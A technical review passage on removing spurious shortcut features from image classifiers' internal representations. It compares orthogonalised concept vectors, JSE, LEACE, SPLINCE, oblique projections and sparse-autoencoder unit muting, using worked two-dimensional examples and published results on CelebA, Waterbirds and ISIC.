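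Co-occurrence alone can make the learned directions of two concepts overlap heavily. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true directions of the shortcut and the task feature were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pattern CAV for the shortcut was (1, 0.75). If half of the images have the shortcut, the pattern CAV for the task feature is (0.75, 1). The two learned directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the true directions are orthogonal.

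### The orthogonality loss

Let *C* be a table with one concept direction per row. Erogullari and colleagues minimise

*L* = *L*<sub>CAV</sub> + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The first term is the usual error of a pattern CAV. If every direction has length one, *CC*ᵀ is the table of all cosine similarities. Subtracting the identity matrix *I* removes the ones on the diagonal, so the second term is the sum of the squared cosines between different directions. Each pair is counted twice, so a pair with a cosine of 0.96 contributes 2 × 0.96² = 1.84. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

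A layer with 512 dimensions has room for 512 directions at right angles to each other, so 40 attributes fit easily.

In the two-dimensional example, the learned directions lie at about 37° and 53° from the shortcut axis. Turning them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular puts them at 0° and 90°, which are the true directions. This works because the true directions are orthogonal and each learned direction contains the same amount of the other feature. Which direction turns depends on how strongly the first term constrains each one, not on the penalty.

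An engineer can also change the penalty for selected pairs of concept directions, such as the most entangled ones, by multiplying their entries in *CC*ᵀ − *I* by a weight β before squaring. Because β is squared too, β = 100 makes the penalty for those pairs 10,000 times as large. A β below 1 reduces the penalty.

To track progress, Erogullari and colleagues give each concept an orthogonality score:

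*O*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 − average of |cos(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>)| over all other concepts *j*

A score of 1 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 0 means it is parallel to all of them. Because the score is an average, it can hide one large overlap. If a shortcut has a cosine of 0.9 with one of 41 other concepts and zero with the rest, its score is 1 − 0.9/41 = 0.98, even though removing its direction would destroy most of the overlapping concept.

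### What happens as α grows

If α is very large, the orthogonality penalty outweighs the first term, and the result is likely to be an arbitrary set of perpendicular vectors that don't represent the concepts. Erogullari and colleagues therefore also monitor AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept lies further along its direction than a random image without it. They suggest stopping training early if AUROC drops too far.

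They tested values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on the VGG16 trained on CelebA, starting from random directions. Orthogonality rose with α until it was perfect. Average AUROC was slightly higher with a small α than with none, and fell sharply when α was large. The best values were between 10⁻⁴ and 1, where the directions were orthogonal and still detected their concepts well.

In other runs, the researchers started from finished pattern CAVs and fine-tuned them for 300 rounds. On both datasets and both networks, the directions became orthogonal or almost orthogonal. AUROC usually rose at first, then declined and settled slightly lower.

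The averages combine gains for some concepts with losses for others. In the VGG16 trained on CelebA, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC and "Young" lost the most, while "Black Hair" barely changed. Some attributes typical of women's photographs gained and others lost, and the same was true of attributes typical of men's.

It isn't clear that the direction for "Young" got worse. The original direction may have detected youth partly through cues such as the absence of gray hair, which help detection but which an engineer doesn't want to remove along with "Young". Excluding those cues would lower AUROC but make the direction better for removing only "Young".

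The two-dimensional example shows how little AUROC depends on getting the direction right. With noise of variance 0.1 on each axis, these are the values for detecting the shortcut:

| Direction | Angle from the true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True direction, (1, 0) | 0° | 98.7% |
| Filter CAV, (1, 0.36) | 20° | 99.3% |
| Pattern CAV, (1, 0.75) | 37° | 98.6% |

The best detector is 20° away from the true direction, and the pattern CAV detects the shortcut almost as well as the true direction does. AUROC can show that a direction has become useless, but not that it is correct.

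*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar evidence from real networks. Directions trained without any examples of the target concept still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary filter CAVs. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary ones probably rely on some of the same misleading cues. For example, one direction for "car" seemed to respond to vegetation and stretches of road.

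### The timestamp and box experiment

To test the method on shortcut removal, Erogullari and colleagues put a timestamp on 40% of CelebA's blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box of varying size, at a random position, to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The timestamp is the shortcut, and the box is a concept that co-occurs with it. They trained a VGG16 on these images to recognise blond hair.

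Next they computed pattern CAVs for 42 concepts: the 40 attributes, the timestamp and the box. They fine-tuned a copy of these directions with the orthogonality loss for 500 rounds, using α = 1 and β = 100. They then applied P-ClArC once with the ordinary timestamp direction and once with the orthogonalised one. The clean test set had no timestamps or boxes, and every image in the attacked test set had a timestamp.

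Erogullari and colleagues present the accuracies in a chart and describe them in words:

| Network | Clean test set | Attacked test set |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Good | Poor |
| P-ClArC, ordinary direction | Much worse than uncorrected | Slightly better than uncorrected |
| P-ClArC, orthogonalised direction | Good | Good |

Heatmaps of the ordinary direction highlighted the box as well as the timestamp, while those of the orthogonalised direction concentrated on the timestamp, with a larger share of the relevance inside its area.

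A rough calculation suggests why the ordinary direction failed on both test sets. Suppose 15% of the faces are blond, which is about the usual share in CelebA. Then 93% of the images with a timestamp show blond hair, against 10% of those without, a difference of 84 percentage points. For the box, the difference is only 40 points. If each feature shifts the activations by the same amount along its own axis, the ordinary direction is

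timestamp + 0.84 × blond hair + 0.4 × box

So the feature that contaminates the direction most is the task feature, and the box comes second.

Ignoring the box, the ordinary timestamp direction is about 40° from the true one. Removing the ordinary direction would leave 64% of the timestamp's effect but only 59% of the blond hair feature along its own axis. This matches the small gain on the attacked set and the large loss on the clean one.

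The direction for blond hair is also contaminated, but less, because only 40% of blond faces have a timestamp. Turning the two directions by equal amounts until they are perpendicular would bring the timestamp direction to within about 9° of the true one. Removing this adjusted direction would leave 16% of the timestamp's effect and preserve 97% of the blond hair feature. Real activations are messier, but the calculation shows that orthogonalisation can fix both problems when the entanglement comes from co-occurrence.

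### What the accuracies leave open

Clean accuracy measures damage to the recognition of blond hair but not of the box, because the clean images have no boxes and the task doesn't need them. The heatmaps suggest that the orthogonalised direction contains less of the box, but only box detectors trained before and after the removal would show whether removing that direction preserves information about the box.

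Sparing the box might not be desirable. The dataset was built with the box in 26% of blond images and about 10% of the others, so the network could have learned it as a weaker shortcut. A correction that protects everything except the timestamp would also protect any such shortcut. An attacked test set with boxes would show whether the network uses it.

Overall accuracy is also a weak measure when the classes are so uneven. If 15% of the test faces are blond, a network that always predicts "not blond" scores 85% on both the clean and attacked sets. The ordinary direction could just as easily have produced such a network, yet it did badly, so this may not be what happened. Accuracy for each class would show whether it did.

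Erogullari and colleagues compare their direction with only one baseline, a pattern CAV computed from images of both classes, which is the kind most affected by the correlation with blond hair. Sampling within one class, which Delzer and Bender call usually necessary, would avoid this. Among blond faces, the box would still be 40 percentage points more common with a timestamp than without, but using only blond faces without boxes would remove that difference. This simpler method needs just three of the 42 labels. It becomes impractical when there are many correlated concepts, because few images match on all of them. A joint loss would be more useful in that case.

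The experiment used one network and one inserted shortcut. Erogullari and colleagues don't say which pairs they emphasized with β = 100, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right pairs in advance.

### Concepts that really share a direction

The method assumes that concept directions should be at right angles. CelebA has labels for both "No Beard" and "Goatee", and adding a goatee to a face makes "No Beard" less true. The correct directions for these two labels must therefore partly oppose each other, but the loss pushes their cosine towards zero, and if it succeeds, at least one of the directions is wrong.

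The same applies when a network represents a shortcut and a task feature along overlapping directions. In the earlier case, the shortcut moves activations along (1, 0) and the task feature moves them along (0.6, 0.8). If an engineer has measured both directions exactly, the orthogonality penalty will make at least one of them inaccurate. The table shows the effects of three possible removals.

| Removed direction | Shortcut's effect that remains | Task feature kept along its own axis |
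|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true shortcut direction | 0% | 64% |
| (0.95, −0.32), both directions turned equally | 32% | 90% |
| (0.8, −0.6), only the shortcut direction turned | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, the removal changes the shortcut's effect from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8). Inserting the shortcut now changes the head's input in the same way as adding 60% of the task feature. No direction in this plane avoids the problem, because the two features share a component and the engineer can only delete it from both or leave it in both.

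*OrthoEraser* (2026) applies a one-sided form of this idea to image generators. It defines a protected set of harmless features and makes its intervention orthogonal to them, so they stay fixed. In a classifier, this would produce the result in the last row of the table whenever the shortcut overlaps with a protected feature.

Orthogonalisation helps when the overlap comes from co-occurrence in the images. When the overlap comes from the network itself, it protects the correlated concept but leaves part of the shortcut in place. An engineer can't tell the two cases apart from the cosine similarity between learned directions, and would need the test with paired images described earlier. Erogullari and colleagues inserted the timestamps themselves, so they could have used the same kind of pairs that Pahde and colleagues used to measure alignment, and checked whether orthogonalising brought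 the direction closer to the timestamp's real effect.

### Concepts without labels

The loss can only separate the shortcut from concepts that have labels. In the timestamp experiment, the researchers had labels for the box, and "blond hair" was one of the 42 concepts, so the loss directly penalized the overlap between the shortcut and the task. In a hospital dataset, features such as young skin or the type of camera may be unlabelled. If an unlabelled feature co-occurs with plasters, it stays in the plaster direction however large α is.

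In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in a VGG16's activations on ISIC2019 images they could explain with labels for nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. At every hidden layer, around 80% or more remained unexplained. Some of this is noise or concepts that the network represents non-linearly, but it could still include many useful features that the 18 labels don't cover.

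Rane and colleagues, who include Pahde and Samek from the work on the orthogonality loss, now argue that making directions orthogonal corrects only one effect of a more basic mistake, which is analysing each concept separately. Their method, ICON, analyses all labelled concepts and the class together. It splits the variation in a layer among them and assigns any shared part to whichever concept contributes most strongly.

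The test of ICON used a network trained without images of black microscope borders, so the network couldn't rely on them. Across nine sets of test images, the correlation between the border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In every set, ICON attributed less than 1% of the total importance to the border in the last two layers, whereas scores from filter and pattern CAVs stayed high. ICON can therefore help an engineer decide whether a shortcut needs removing, but it doesn't remove shortcuts.

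Predicting the activations from all the labels at once with a regression could also give better directions for removal, because it estimates the effect of each concept while holding the others constant. In the two-dimensional example, it would give (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the true directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it would give those instead, because it doesn't force the directions to be orthogonal. It still requires labels for the relevant concepts, and it becomes unreliable when two concepts almost always occur together.

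### Less overlap without an orthogonality loss

Some ordinary methods already produce directions with little overlap. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared 16 ways of finding a concept direction in large pretrained vision transformers. The orthogonality loss is not among them. For each concept, they recorded its highest cosine similarity with any other concept. They also projected its direction out and measured how much accuracy changed on images without the concept. The CelebA task was to classify faces as male or female, and the ISIC task was to classify skin lesions. These are averages for one of the transformers, DINOv2:

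| Method | CelebA, highest similarity | CelebA, damage in points | ISIC, highest similarity | ISIC, damage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern CAV | 0.82 | 15.3 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| Filter CAV, logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Filter CAV, SVM | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 6.1 |

On these figures, an SVM seems to achieve what the orthogonality loss is meant to achieve, and it needs labels for only one concept at a time. But the table shows that overlap predicts damage poorly. AurA, which weights each channel by how well it detects the concept on its own, overlaps slightly more than the pattern CAV on CelebA but does about one twenty-fifth of the damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues also conclude that how well a direction detects a concept doesn't predict how much damage it will cause.

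Part of the pattern CAV's damage may come from the projection they used, which lacks P-ClArC's reference point.

A direction can also do little damage because it removes little of the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this on a different transformer, SigLIP, using pairs of images with and without a watermark. For one combination of watermark and class, removing the SVM direction left 39% of the accuracy loss that the watermark had caused, while removing the pattern CAV left 11%. For another combination, the figures were 69% and 19%.

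## Projections that protect information about the class label

The orthogonality loss treats the class label like any other concept. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) instead uses the label to decide which directions to remove, and SPLINCE uses it to decide what the removal must leave unchanged. JSE and SPLINCE need images labeled for both the class and the shortcut.

### Estimating shortcut and task directions together

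Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for a set of shortcut directions and a set of task directions, with every direction in one set at a right angle to every direction in the other. JSE's basic step trains two logistic regressions on the same activations, one to predict the shortcut and one to predict the class. It minimises

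loss(shortcut classifier) + loss(class classifier), subject to *w*<sub>shortcut</sub> · *w*<sub>task</sub> = 0

When trained separately, a shortcut classifier tends to tilt towards the task feature, and a class classifier towards the shortcut. The constraint works against this because if the shortcut vector turns towards the task feature, the class vector has to turn away from that feature, and vice versa.

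A network usually spreads a feature over several directions, so JSE repeats the step many times:

1. Fit the two classifiers and scale their weight vectors to length one.
2. Test whether the task vector really represents the task. If it passes, project it out and return to step 1 with what remains of the activations.
3. If it fails, there is no detectable task information left. Test the current shortcut vector. If it passes, keep it, project it out of the original activations, and start again from step 1.
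4. Stop when a shortcut vector fails its test. Project all the kept shortcut directions out of the original activations and train a new linear head.

Before JSE keeps a shortcut direction, it removes the task information that the shortcut classifier could have used, which INLP does not do. The extra computation is small because each fit is a small logistic regression.

### Deciding whether a direction belongs to the shortcut

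A shortcut vector must predict the shortcut better than always guessing the more common label would, and better than it predicts the class. Task vectors must meet the same two conditions with shortcut and class swapped. INLP applies only the first condition, so it goes on to delete task features that happen to predict the shortcut.

In the running example, the task axis predicts the shortcut with 87.5% accuracy but the class with 100%, so JSE assigns the axis to the task and does not remove it.

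JSE uses a t-test at the 5% level to compare the classifiers' losses on validation images. It gives equal weight to the four groups formed by class and shortcut, so images in which the two disagree count as much as images in which they agree. With this weighting, the task axis in the running example predicts the shortcut only 50% of the time, and the difference between the two features is much clearer. Holstege and colleagues found that an ordinary average gave worse results on Waterbirds when the correlation was strong.

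The weighting requires images from all four groups, so an engineer using the ISIC archive data would first have to paste plasters into some of the melanoma images.

The second test can also go wrong if one label is much easier to predict than the other. A plaster is probably easier to detect than a malignant lesion, so a direction that represents malignancy imperfectly might still predict plasters better, and JSE would delete it. An engineer can correct for this by measuring the difference in loss between the first pair of classifiers and allowing for it in later tests. In simulated data with an easy shortcut, this allowance prevented a drop in accuracy at a correlation of 0.9.

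### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

For the image experiments, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with different correlations between shortcut and class. The shortcut was the background in Waterbirds and the person's sex in CelebA. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair. They compressed the last layer's activations to 300 dimensions, removed the shortcut, and trained a new linear head. They tested on images in which shortcut and class were uncorrelated.

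The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, when the shortcut and class agreed in 90% of the training images. RLACE trains a projection to stop linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

| Method | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.7 | 72.4 | 78.9 | 55.3 |
| Adversarial removal | 84.5 | 70.2 | 79.6 | 57.0 |
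| INLP | 82.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| RLACE | 77.5 | 57.4 | 73.4 | 57.2 |
| LEACE | 78.5 | 61.1 | 73.5 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 90.4 | 87.8 | 84.9 | 74.4 |

JSE is the only method that clearly improves on the uncorrected network. On Waterbirds, LEACE and RLACE lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. Correlation in the training data is the likely cause, because without it all six rows are within about two points of each other on both datasets.

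The uncorrected network recognised 98.4% of landbirds on land but only 72.9% of waterbirds on land, as expected of a network that relies on the background. After LEACE, it recognised 61.1% of the landbirds and 95.4% of the waterbirds. The new head had apparently learned to treat a land background as evidence for a waterbird. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of features that Kumar and colleagues described.

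The same reversal occurs in the running example, where removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) makes the shortcut count against the class. With noisy activations, the refitted head misclassifies about 38% of images in which the two features agree, but only about 1% of those in which they disagree.

JSE's advantage shrinks when very few images break the correlation. When the label and the shortcut agree in 95% of images, its worst-group accuracy falls to 83.3% on Waterbirds and 71.1% on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues suspect that there are too few counterexamples to separate the two features reliably. In their simulations, more data helped JSE but made INLP worse, because INLP detected more reliably that the task feature predicts the shortcut.

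The researchers also measured information loss directly in the simulations, which most studies of concept removal don't do. The activations were 20 random numbers, of which one was the shortcut feature and another was the task feature. After each removal, they tried to reconstruct both features from what was left. JSE preserved the task feature, while the other methods lost at least part of it. LEACE also left some information about the shortcut feature, even though it prevented linear classifiers from predicting the shortcut's label.

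These simulated features were at right angles, as JSE assumes. When the researchers reduced the angle to 75°, a mild overlap with a cosine of 0.26, JSE removed a small part of the task direction and left a small part of the shortcut, but it still did better than the alternatives. Bareeva and colleagues measured cosines of up to 0.90 in EfficientNet-B0, and the simulation is not good evidence of how JSE would perform with that much overlap.

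On text, JSE has no clear advantage. In one experiment, the shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of a sentence. When the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, worst group accuracy was 49.7% without correction, 63.4% with JSE and 67.6% with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the two concepts overlap in the language model.

### Sliding along the removed direction

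A projection moves every activation along the removed direction until it reaches a chosen line or plane. In an orthogonal projection, such as P-ClArC, that line or plane is perpendicular to the removed direction. In an oblique projection, an engineer can tilt the line or plane to contain the protected feature.

In the previous section's example, the shortcut moved activations along (1, 0) and the task feature moved them along (0.6, 0.8). Every orthogonal projection either damaged the task feature or left part of the shortcut. An oblique projection can remove the shortcut's effect completely and leave the task feature unchanged by sliding activations along (1, 0) until they reach the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8). An image with both features moves from (1.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8).

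However, the projection also amplifies random variation along the protected feature. The amplification factor is 1 divided by the sine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1.25 here. If the cosine of the angle were 0.9, the factor would be 2.3.

An oblique projection can't correct a badly estimated shortcut direction, however. Return to the network that represents the shortcut along (1, 0) and the task feature along (0, 1), but for which the learned shortcut direction is *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The oblique projection that removes *v* and leaves the task axis intact is

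*h*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) = (0, *a*<sub>2</sub> − 0.75*a*<sub>1</sub>)

The projection turns the learned direction, (0.8, 0.6), into (0, 0) and leaves the task feature, (0, 1), unchanged. It also turns the pure shortcut, (1, 0), into (0, −0.75), which is a negative amount of the task feature. A frozen head with weights (1, 1) then gives an image with only the shortcut a score of −0.75, so the shortcut counts as evidence against the class. An image with both features scores 0.25, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the head wrongly rejects it.

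A clean test set would not reveal this damage, because clean images in this example lie on the task axis. The projection doesn't move them, so clean accuracy stays at 100%. On an attacked test set, the same head would reject every image.

### SPLINCE

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLINCE, which an earlier version of the paper called SPLICE. It chooses an oblique projection from the data. Let *c* be the shortcut label, *y* the class label, and *μ* the mean activation of all images. SPLINCE looks for a matrix *P* that satisfies

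*P* cov(*a*, *c*) = 0

*P* cov(*a*, *y*) = cov(*a*, *y*)

and, among all such matrices, minimises the average squared change to the activations:

average of ‖*P*(*a* − *μ*) − (*a* − *μ*)‖²

The corrected activation is *μ* + *P*(*a* − *μ*). The first constraint guarantees that linear classifiers can't predict the shortcut. The second keeps the covariance between the activations and the class label unchanged. LEACE minimises the same quantity under only the first constraint.

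For one yes/no shortcut and a yes/no class, the solution has a simple form:

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *u* · *g*ᵀ(*a* − *μ*), with *g*ᵀ*u* = 1 and *g*ᵀ*p* = 0

where *u* is the pattern CAV of the shortcut and *p* is the pattern CAV of the class. Both LEACE and SPLINCE subtract a multiple of *u*. They differ in the vector that measures how much to subtract. LEACE uses the least-squares filter for the shortcut, while SPLINCE uses a vector *g* at a right angle to *p*, so moving an activation along the class direction doesn't change the amount subtracted. The two methods coincide if LEACE's filter already happens to be at a right angle to *p*.

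No solution exists if *u* and *p* are parallel, because *P* would have to both delete and preserve the same direction. This happens, for example, when the shortcut appears in every image of one class and in none of the other. With several classes or shortcuts, no solution exists if the span of the shortcut covariances and the span of the class covariances share a direction.

### The protected covariance contains the shortcut

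SPLINCE protects the covariance with the class label, which differs from the task feature if the label is correlated with the shortcut. In the running example, where half of the images have the shortcut, the shortcut's pattern CAV is (1, 0.75) and the class's is (0.75, 1), where the 0.75 comes entirely from the shortcut.

The table compares the scores of a frozen head with weights (1, 1), with the reference point at the origin for every projection.

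| Image | Before | Orthogonal projection | Oblique, task axis protected | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 1 | −0.12 | −0.75 | −3 |
| Task feature only | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 4 |
| Both features | 2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, SPLINCE is the only correction here that lets the frozen head classify all four kinds of image correctly. SPLINCE itself uses the overall mean as its reference point, which is (0.5, 0.525) in this example. That would raise its four scores by about 0.42, and the score for the image with neither feature would then be just below the cut-off.

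But SPLINCE has also made the shortcut's effect on the score larger. Pasting the shortcut onto an image used to raise the score by 1, and now it lowers the score by 3. Before the correction, images with the task feature scored 1.75 higher on average than images without it, with 1 point coming from the task feature and 0.75 from the shortcuts that accompany it. SPLINCE has to preserve this whole gap, including the shortcut's contribution. It does so by making the task feature worth 4 points and the shortcut worth −3, since 4 − 3 × 0.75 = 1.75.

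With the usual variance of 0.1 on each axis, the standard deviation of the noise in the score also rises from 0.45 to 1.58. Images with both features score only 1 point more than images with neither, so the head would misclassify about a third of all images. Real layers have many more dimensions, so the effect may be smaller there.

Giving the four groups equal weight when computing both covariances would avoid the problem in this example. Shortcut and class would no longer be correlated, and the two directions would become (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the network with overlapping features, the directions would become (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and SPLINCE would become the oblique projection that removed the shortcut without damage. However, the guarantee against linear classifiers would then hold for the reweighted images but not for the original dataset, where the task feature still predicts the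 shortcut.

### Frozen and refitted heads

In the last table, every score after the orthogonal projection is multiplied by 6.25 under the oblique projection and by 25 under SPLINCE. All three projections delete the same direction and leave the same coordinate at different scales. A new head could undo the scaling by adjusting its weights.

This is a case of the equivalence mentioned earlier, which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves for any two projections that delete exactly the same directions. The proof sets three conditions on the new head:

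- it depends on the activations only through a dot product with its weights, as in linear or logistic regression;
- its training loss has a single best solution;
- the training includes no penalty on the weights.

The proof shows that an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected activations, so a linear head can make the same predictions from either set. The amount of linear information lost about the class therefore depends only on what the projection deletes, regardless of where it puts the rest.

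A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence because a coordinate that the projection has stretched needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The equivalence also requires a single best solution, which may not exist in practice. If a linear head can separate the training images perfectly, an unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution, because increasing its weights can always lower its loss. Image networks often fit their training data perfectly, as the one in Delzer and Bender's tissue experiment did, although the classes may no longer be perfectly separable after the shortcut direction is removed.

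SPLINCE therefore offers no advantage over LEACE to an engineer who refits the head without a penalty. JSE can still improve on LEACE because it deletes different directions. If the conditions held for the Waterbirds experiment, SPLINCE would have matched LEACE's worst-group accuracy of about 61%, compared with 88% for JSE.

JSE gets this result by giving up linear guardedness. In the running example, it keeps the task axis, which a classifier can still use to predict the shortcut. This would be a serious drawback if the goal were to hide a person's sex from a classifier, but it is usually acceptable for shortcut removal, because a lesion classifier is allowed to use signs of a benign mole even if those signs also predict a plaster.

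SPLINCE can help more when the head stays frozen, as it does in P-ClArC. The published evidence for this comes from text. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports better results than earlier methods on short biographies, using a refitted head with a penalty, and on a test of gender stereotypes in language models with frozen heads. Its only image experiment applies the projections to black-and-white pictures for visual comparison. The paper reports no accuracy for an image classifier, so SPLINCE's effect on a frozen vision network with a strong shortcut remains unmeasured.

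## Removing several finer features instead of one direction

Most of the corrections so far remove one direction for each shortcut. Some newer methods split the network's activations or weights into thousands of smaller parts, then switch off the parts related to the shortcut. If some parts respond only to the shortcut, an engineer can switch those off without harming the task feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

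A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection. Its first layer computes a number *f*<sub>*j*</sub> for each of many units, most of which are zero for any given image. Its second layer multiplies each number by that unit's vector *d*<sub>*j*</sub> and adds up the results:

*a* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

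Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the |*f*<sub>*j*</sub>|, which keeps most units at zero. It uses no concept labels. A network's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each unit will instead represent one recognisable thing, such as a blue plaster. To remove a shortcut, an engineer sets the units that represent it to zero and passes the reconstructed activation to the original head.

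In principle, muting does less damage than a projection. If the shortcut's units are already zero for a clean image, muting them changes nothing, so no separate detector is needed. The units' vectors also don't have to be at right angles. In the earlier network, the shortcut moves activations along (1, 0) and the task feature moves them along (0.6, 0.8). An image with both features has activations (1.6, 0.8), which an SAE with one unit for each feature would write as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8). Muting the shortcut unit leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the whole task feature.

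But an SAE may not learn these two units. If all the vectors have length one, the image with both features adds 2 to the penalty when two units represent it, but only 1.79 when a single unit along (1.6, 0.8) does. The more often the two features occur together, the more training favours a combined unit, and muting that unit would delete both features.

### Muting 1% of the units

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested muting on AlexNet and ResNet50 networks that they had fine-tuned for each task:

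1. Train an SAE on the activations of the training images just before the final layer.
2. On a small set of labelled images, compute the correlation between each unit's activation and the presence of the shortcut (1 or 0).
3. Mute the 1% of units with the highest correlations.
4. Reconstruct the activations and pass them to the unchanged head.

In Ahsan and colleagues' version of the ISIC data, plasters appear in 50% of the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds are on the matching background. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after muting, with 25 labelled images per group. They report accuracy for the worst group and the average. Because the test groups are the same size, the mean of the other three groups can be calculated from those two figures.

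| Dataset and network | Worst group | Average | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5 → 74.9 | 71.6 → 83.0 | 84.3 → 85.7 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 → 52.8 | 74.2 → 78.5 | 86.1 → 87.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 → 83.3 | 82.7 → 90.8 | 87.6 → 93.3 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 → 41.2 | 66.8 → 70.5 | 82.3 → 80.3 |

For ISIC, the worst group is malignant lesions with a plaster, and ResNet50's accuracy on this group more than doubles. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for all images with and without the shortcut. Average accuracy on the other three groups improves in three of the four cases, but this could hide a drop in one group. For example, benign lesions with plasters may become harder to classify once the plaster cue is gone.

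Muting works least well for AlexNet on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the other groups falls by two points, and worst-group accuracy reaches only 50.3% with 200 labelled images per group. Two retraining methods reached 58.4% and 53.1% with 25 per group. Ahsan and colleagues observe that muting works consistently when specific units clearly encode the shortcut, as in ResNet50 on ISIC. AlexNet's units may each encode both the background and the bird.

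They also varied the share of muted units for ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of the units. They take this as a sign that the SAE separates the shortcut from the task features well. But unless most of the units were already inactive, muting 70% of them must also delete a lot of other information, and accuracy on a two-class task doesn't measure that loss.

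### What a ranking by correlation selects

A unit can correlate with the shortcut because it represents a feature that co-occurs with the shortcut. In the running example with groups of equal size, a unit that detects the task feature perfectly has a correlation of 0.75 with the shortcut, while a unit that responds only to green plasters, which make up a fifth of all plasters, has a correlation of 0.33. Muting units in order of their correlation with the shortcut would therefore start with the task feature.

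Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by taking equal numbers of labelled images from all four groups. Class and shortcut are then uncorrelated, so a unit for the task feature scores about zero. When they instead used labelled images from only one class, ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC was nearly the same, at 74.3%. This version would also work on the original ISIC archive data.

Neither kind of sampling protects other features that co-occur with the shortcut. If half of the benign images in the earlier young skin example have plasters, a unit for young skin has a correlation of 0.41, which also ranks it above the unit for green plasters. With only 50 labelled images, roughly two in every thousand unrelated units would also have a correlation above 0.4 by chance.

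The sign of the correlation also affects which units are removed. In Waterbirds, a unit for land is as informative about the background as a unit for water, but if the ranking puts the highest positive correlations with water first, the land unit comes last and is kept.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) measures how strongly each part of a representation correlates with the class, without using shortcut labels. It assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly than task features, and trains the classifier to be less sensitive to the most correlated parts. This assumption would probably fail on the ISIC archive data. Plasters never appear beside malignant lesions there, but they appear in fewer than half of the benign images, so their correlation with the diagnosis is only 0.30. The method would suppress any lesion feature with a higher correlation more strongly than it suppresses the plasters.

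*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits weights instead. It adds the shortcut as an extra class to a copy of the network, trains that output on labelled images, and finds the edit that would remove the extra class. It then applies the same edit to the original network. The extra output is a learned detector, so, like a filter CAV, it may rely on co-occurring features.

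One advantage of SAE units is that they can be inspected before being muted. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this for chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. From an SAE with 12,288 units, they kept the 120 that best separated images with and without the disease. They then asked the language model to rate how far each unit marked something other than evidence of the disease. It gave 38 a high rating, including units for drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

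Fel and colleagues used these units to sort images into two sets instead of muting them. They computed directions from the difference between the sets, then trained a new final layer with a penalty on its sensitivity to those directions. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the units covered several shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without correction, and in several cases the penalty raised it to at least the 56.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. The test set has only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Deleting eight directions outright would create more chances of overlap with task features than deleting one.

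### Smaller gains in CLIP

CLIP is a network trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. It can classify an image without training on the task by comparing the image's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a waterbird".

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 units on each layer of CLIP's image network. They muted every unit whose average activation on images with the shortcut exceeded its average on images without it by more than a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximized overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images.

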